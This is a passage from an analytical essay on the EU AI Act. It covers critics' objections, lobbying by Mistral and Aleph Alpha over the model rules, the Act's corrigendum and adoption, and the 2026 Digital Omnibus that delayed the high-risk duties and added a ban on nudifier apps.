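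The coalition also objected that AI in the EU's large migration databases, such as Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints, would not have to comply until 2030. It pointed out that European companies were still allowed to export systems banned in the EU. The June text had gone further by covering providers based in the EU that sold banned systems abroad.

Public authorities must normally register their use of high-risk systems in a public database. Under Article 49(4), police, migration and border authorities register less information, in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi regretted this because public scrutiny matters most where decisions can be a matter of life or death. There are good reasons not to tell suspects which tools the police have, but it is harder to justify keeping asylum seekers or journalists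 from knowing even that an authority uses a particular type of system.

The fundamental rights impact assessment also lost some of its force. Parliament's version required an organisation to check that its use of a system complied with fundamental rights law, and to plan how to reduce any harm it identified. Without such a plan, it could not use the system. The adopted Article 27 requires the organisation to list the risks and the measures to take if they materialise. Amnesty and its partners objected that the article does not require anyone to judge whether the risks are acceptable. The negotiators also removed a requirement to involve outside groups and the people affected.

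Most of these complaints were still current in 2026. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, about that year's amendment to the Act, says that using emotion recognition against migrants and exporting surveillance technology are still legal.

### What companies complained about

Companies objected less to the Act's aims than to the difficulty of complying with it. CCIA Europe (2024), which represents large technology companies, said on 2 February that many rules remained unclear and could slow down new products. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2024) welcomed that the Act prevented divergent national laws, but thought it needed so much secondary legislation and guidance that investors couldn't be sure what it meant. ECNL disagreed with the trade associations on most other points, but it also complained of legal uncertainty, which it blamed on the rush to finish.

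DIGITALEUROPE (2024), another industry association, objected that companies were supposed to rely on harmonised standards that did not exist yet. These standards are technical documents that set out exactly how to meet the Act's requirements. The association wanted the EU to build on more than 100 existing international standards and to offer an online tool for companies to find out which risk category they were in.

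DIGITALEUROPE also said that the Act would burden European companies in ways that companies elsewhere would escape. That is only partly true, since foreign companies have to meet the same rules to sell in the EU. Its examples of firms that Europe might lose were Corti, a Danish start-up whose voice recognition supports medical staff in emergencies, and OnCompass, a Hungarian start-up that looks for cancer in scans. Both were expanding in the United States before the Act became law, so they are weak evidence of its effects.

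DIGITALEUROPE complained that EU digital laws overlapped, and counted up to a dozen that a company might have to follow. Software that helps diagnose patients, for example, may have to satisfy the EU's rules on medical devices, the GDPR and the AI Act. A study for Parliament's industry committee, published in October 2025, supported this complaint. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, GDPR, DMA*, the study found several cases in which EU digital laws require redundant impact assessments.

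The cost figures need more caution. Before the December deal, DIGITALEUROPE had estimated the cost to a start-up at well over €300,000, as Finextra's *AI Act* reported. CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, from March 2026, gives up to €319,000 in initial costs for a small or medium-sized company, then up to €150,000 a year. It also cites an estimate of €600,000, enough to cut profits by 30–40%.

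According to the notes to the same statement (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026), the lower figure comes from the Commission's own impact assessment. The higher one comes from a 2025 study published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which belongs to a venture capital firm. That figure includes certification and staff, which a company would have to pay for, but both publishers have an interest in lighter rules. All these costs fall on companies that develop high-risk systems, and most small companies that use AI don't develop such systems.

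### Lobbying over the model rules

The heads of Europe's two best-known model developers were fairly content with the final text. Arthur Mensch of the French start-up Mistral AI called it "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Germany's Aleph Alpha said it was fine. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, quoted both as evidence that the companies had got what they wanted.

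In June 2023 Parliament had voted to place duties on every developer of a "foundation model", its term for a large general-purpose model, even if the developer released it openly. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy, involve independent experts, check their data for bias, run a quality management system and register the model. In the adopted Act, Article 55 requires risk assessment and adversarial testing only for models with systemic risk.

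Corporate Europe Observatory attributed this change largely to Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees, but within about two months its representatives had met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had called for more regulation while in office. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. It argued that the EU should regulate applications but not the models themselves, and the German government took up this argument.

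Influence of this kind is hard to prove, because France and Germany had their own reasons to protect domestic companies. The best evidence is from Stanislas Polu of Dust, another French start-up. After a dinner with President Macron, he wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. But the companies didn't get everything they wanted, since Parliament kept binding rules for models and France failed to get a higher computing threshold.

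Corporate Europe Observatory complained that GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold at the time. If so, the Act would initially have required just one developer to test its model for systemic risks. There is a reasonable case for starting with the largest models, because new and dangerous abilities are likely to appear in them first, their developers can afford the tests, and anyone planning a training run can estimate how much computing it will take. A fixed threshold also covers more models as training runs grow.

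One objection to the final text, which Kim van Sparrentak had touched on in the debate, is that smaller models can do harm too. A company that builds recruitment software on a small model must test the finished product, because recruitment is a high-risk use. But no such test applies if someone uses the same model to write malware or harass people. Parliament's June text would have made the model's developer look for those risks before release. The final text requires this only for models with systemic risk.

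The argument continued over the code of practice, which was meant to help model developers comply with the Act. Industry groups complained that it would add requirements not in the Act, according to Stieffatre in *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's overly complex implementation risks penalising EU*. But Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl say in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the drafting and lobbied the Commission to weaken the code.

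## From the vote to a law in force, and its amendment in 2026

After the vote of 13 March 2024, the AI Act still needed a corrected text, the Council's approval, two signatures and publication. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, about two months later than expected, which delayed its first duties. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, six days before many of its rules on high-risk systems were due to apply.

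### The corrected text

Members had voted on a text that the lawyer-linguists had not yet checked. Parliament fixes such texts after adoption with a formal correction called a corrigendum, and it published the one for the AI Act on 16 April. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the corrigendum fixed errors in language, numbering and references. The annex listing serious crimes, for example, now refers to the correct ban.

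The procedure is in Rule 241 of Parliament's rules, in the version then in force (European Parliament, 2023). Because the text was a joint agreement, the President first had to get the other institutions to accept the corrections. The committees responsible then had to be satisfied that there were errors and that a corrigendum was the right way to fix them. After that, the President announced the corrigendum to the chamber. It counted as approved unless a political group, or about one in twenty members, asked for a vote within 24 hours.

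Nobody did, as the German internet industry association eco noted in *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2024). Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024) dates the approval to 24 April.

The Left, most of whose members had voted against the Act, could have demanded a vote on the corrections without the support of other groups. It had little to gain, since rejecting the corrections would only have sent them back to committee. But this was the last session before the June elections, so even a short delay could have left the matter to the next Parliament.

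### Approval by the governments

The Council approved the corrected text on 21 May 2024, at a meeting of ministers for transport, telecommunications and energy. The AI Act was an "A" item, which ministers normally approve without debate because the member states' ambassadors have already settled it. The ambassadors had cleared it on 15 May. Since the Council accepted Parliament's position unchanged, the law was adopted at first reading.

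All 27 governments approved the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024). A qualified majority of 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population would have been enough. The Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2024) record no vote against the Act, although they record Hungary voting against three energy laws on the same list. Breton wrote that Europe was "speaking with one voice on AI", according to Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

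Austria voted in favour but attached a statement with objections much like the campaigners'. It considered the exceptions for live face recognition too far-reaching, even with the safeguards negotiators had added. It wanted bans on police use of face recognition on recordings, on emotion recognition and on sorting people by biometric traits, and it doubted that a law on product markets should regulate policing at all. At least one government therefore shared the concerns of Vitanov's side, although in the March debate he had blamed the governments for the Act's shortcomings.

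Austria also objected to the rules on regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which companies test AI under an authority's supervision. The Act shields participants from some fines and lets them reuse personal data collected for other purposes. Austria thought both provisions conflicted with the GDPR. It also complained that the Commission could add new high-risk uses only within the eight areas already in Annex III. If virtual assistants proved dangerous to consumers, for instance, the Commission could not add them.

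France attached a statement too, mostly about the burden on companies. It asked the Commission to avoid duplicating the rules for particular industries, and to protect business secrets when deciding how much developers must reveal about their training data. It also wanted the criteria for classifying general-purpose models updated as technology advances. These criteria include the computing threshold, which France had already disputed during the negotiations.

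### How the bans slipped into 2025

The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024, so its full title carries that date. The EU's Official Journal published it on 12 July. The Act entered into force on 1 August, the twentieth day after publication.

Under the text adopted in March, the bans were to apply six months after entry into force. Agence Europe still expected the Act to enter into force at the end of May, so the bans would have applied from around the end of November. By the day of the Council's approval, the German digital association Bitkom thought the Act would enter into force in late June or early July at the earliest (*AI Act clears final hurdle*, 2024).

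Benifei had told the chamber that the bans would apply by the end of 2024. To meet that date, the Act had to enter into force by the end of June, which required the Official Journal to publish it by about 10 June. The presidents didn't sign it until 13 June. Even if the Journal had published it that day, the bans would not have applied until the first days of January. It published the Act on 12 July, so the bans applied from 2 February 2025. Benifei's promise was reasonable when he made it, but it depended on steps that Parliament didn't control.

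The Official Journal had published the Act in all the EU's official languages, and some mistakes remained after the check. In September 2025 the Council circulated corrections to nine language versions, none of them English, in *Legislative acts and other instruments* (2025). Most were minor. The corrections changed the Spanish word for "deepfake" and the Hungarian term for "serious incident".

The German text, however, was missing a "not" in its definition of a biometric categorisation system. The Act's definition excludes features that are a minor, technically necessary part of another commercial service, such as a filter that lets shoppers try on glasses on screen. Read literally, the German definition covered only such features, and so excluded most of the systems that the ban on inferring race or religion from biometric data was meant to stop. That ban had already applied for more than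 seven months. A court would probably have noticed the mistake by comparing the other languages, but a company reading only the German text might have missed it.

The corrections of April 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Legislative acts and other instruments* (2026), left the substance of the Act unchanged. They removed two stray letters from an annex in the Spanish version and renumbered a paragraph in the Dutch version, where the article on reporting serious incidents had two paragraphs numbered 11.

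### The original timetable

Article 113 of the published Act replaced the periods counted in months with calendar dates. It set four main stages:

- On 2 February 2025, the bans and the general provisions began to apply, including the duty to train staff who work with AI.
- On 2 August 2025, the duties on general-purpose models followed, together with the rules on supervisory authorities and most penalties.
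- On 2 August 2026, most of the remaining rules were due, including those on chatbots, deepfakes and the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.
- On 2 August 2027, the rules were due for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

In its press release on the March vote, Parliament said that the obligations for high-risk systems would apply after 36 months. This was true only of AI in regulated products; the period for the listed uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing, was 24 months. A recruitment software company that relied on the press release would have planned for August 2027, a year too late.

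### The campaign for a delay

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on time in August 2025, although the code of practice had appeared only on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026. The Act also gave developers two more years to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

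In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, wrote an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Mistral's chief executive had called the final text "perfectly manageable" in 2024, so his company's support for the letter suggests that implementation was part of the problem. The Commission replied that there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed one for high-risk systems.

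The main reason was that the harmonised standards, whose absence DIGITALEUROPE had criticised in 2024, were still not ready. For example, the Act requires a recruitment program to be accurate and its training data to be suitable, but an engineer needs to know what to measure and how. A company that follows a published harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without one, the company has to show in its own way that it complies, and may find out only during an inspection that the authority disagrees.

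In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these documents by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, as Marcelin explains in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service. Setting up supervision in the member states was also proving difficult.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. An "omnibus" is a law that amends several others at once. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available for the listed uses, and twelve months after for regulated products. If it gave no confirmation, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The final law dropped the condition and kept those two dates.

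### Parliament votes again

Parliament's rapporteurs for the omnibus were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal. Parliament approved the omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release.

| | AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| For | 523 (85%) | 423 (65%) |
| Against | 46 (7%) | 57 (9%) |
| Abstained | 49 (8%) | 174 (27%) |

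The omnibus passed comfortably, but more than a quarter of the members who took part abstained. The figures don't show that support for the AI Act had fallen, since the 2024 elections had changed the membership and members were voting on a different question. A vote against the omnibus could come from a strong supporter of the Act who objected to delaying its protections, or from a strong critic who objected to keeping most of its duties.

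The Council gave its approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The presidents signed the law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. This time the law took effect three days after publication instead of twenty, because the old deadline of 2 August was close. The delay therefore became law less than a week before companies would otherwise have had to comply.

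### What changed and what did not

The table compares the dates in the 2024 Act with those that apply after the amendment.

| Rules | 2024 Act | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission fines for developers of these models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
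| Machine-readable marking by AI generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-made child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

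The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. It also postponed duties on the organisations that use these systems. The fundamental rights impact assessment, Benifei's favourite provision, now applies only from December 2027, as do the limits on police searches of recordings. The delay does not affect the rules on live face recognition, which are part of the bans.

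Some changes to the high-risk rules are permanent. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission can add requirements for AI under the EU's existing machinery law. For medical devices, toys, lifts and boats, the Commission can limit how the AI Act applies where the law for that product already has similar requirements. These changes partly address DIGITALEUROPE's 2024 complaint about overlapping laws. The omnibus also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger ones.

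The AI Office gained clearer powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own language model. National authorities remain responsible for some of these systems, including those used by police, border authorities, courts and financial institutions.

The most visible addition is a ninth ban, on AI that generates or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The ban also covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits McNamara with leading the effort to include it.

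The ban affects more than apps sold for undressing people in photographs. Providers may not put AI systems on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against creating such material, such as software that detects abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). This requirement matters for general image generators, whose users may try to get around the filters. The maximum fine is the same as for the other bans.

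The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Only providers of AI generators that came onto the market before 2 August 2026 had extra time to mark their output as artificial, and it ended the same day. Providers who fail to mark their output now risk a fine, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

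### Was the delay justified?

The case for the delay is strongest for small companies. A large provider can pay lawyers and engineers to work out what Article 9 means by an "acceptable" risk, and can afford to change its product if an authority disagrees, while a start-up may have to guess. If the duties had started before the standards were ready, companies might also have spent money on one method of compliance and then had to replace it a year later.

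But companies had known the requirements themselves since 2024, and a provider can check its training data for bias without a European standard for doing so. The delay also leaves the people the rules are meant to protect with fewer safeguards. Someone whom a recruitment program rejects in early 2027 can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but the AI Act will not yet have required the program's provider to look for bias before selling it, or to keep the records that could help prove discrimination.

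In November 2025 more than 120 organisations, including EDRi, objected to the Commission's wider package, which also proposed changes to data protection law, calling it the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in the EU's history. That description fits the final AI law alone less well, since the law kept the original bans and added another. But it left open the gaps that AlgorithmWatch had criticised since 2024, such as the use of emotion recognition on migrants.

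Critics of overregulation were also disappointed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus only postponed the problem, with changes "more cosmetic than real". This is too harsh in the case of machinery makers, who no longer have to apply the AI Act directly. But she is largely right about companies selling recruitment software. Apart from lighter paperwork for smaller firms, most of their duties are unchanged and will apply 16 months later.

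The extra time will help only if the standards are finished. By October 2026, according to Marcelin, CEN and CENELEC had published one standard, on the quality management systems providers must run, and were still working on the rest. The Commission's original proposal had the same final deadlines, so it would not have solved this problem either. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another delay in 2027.
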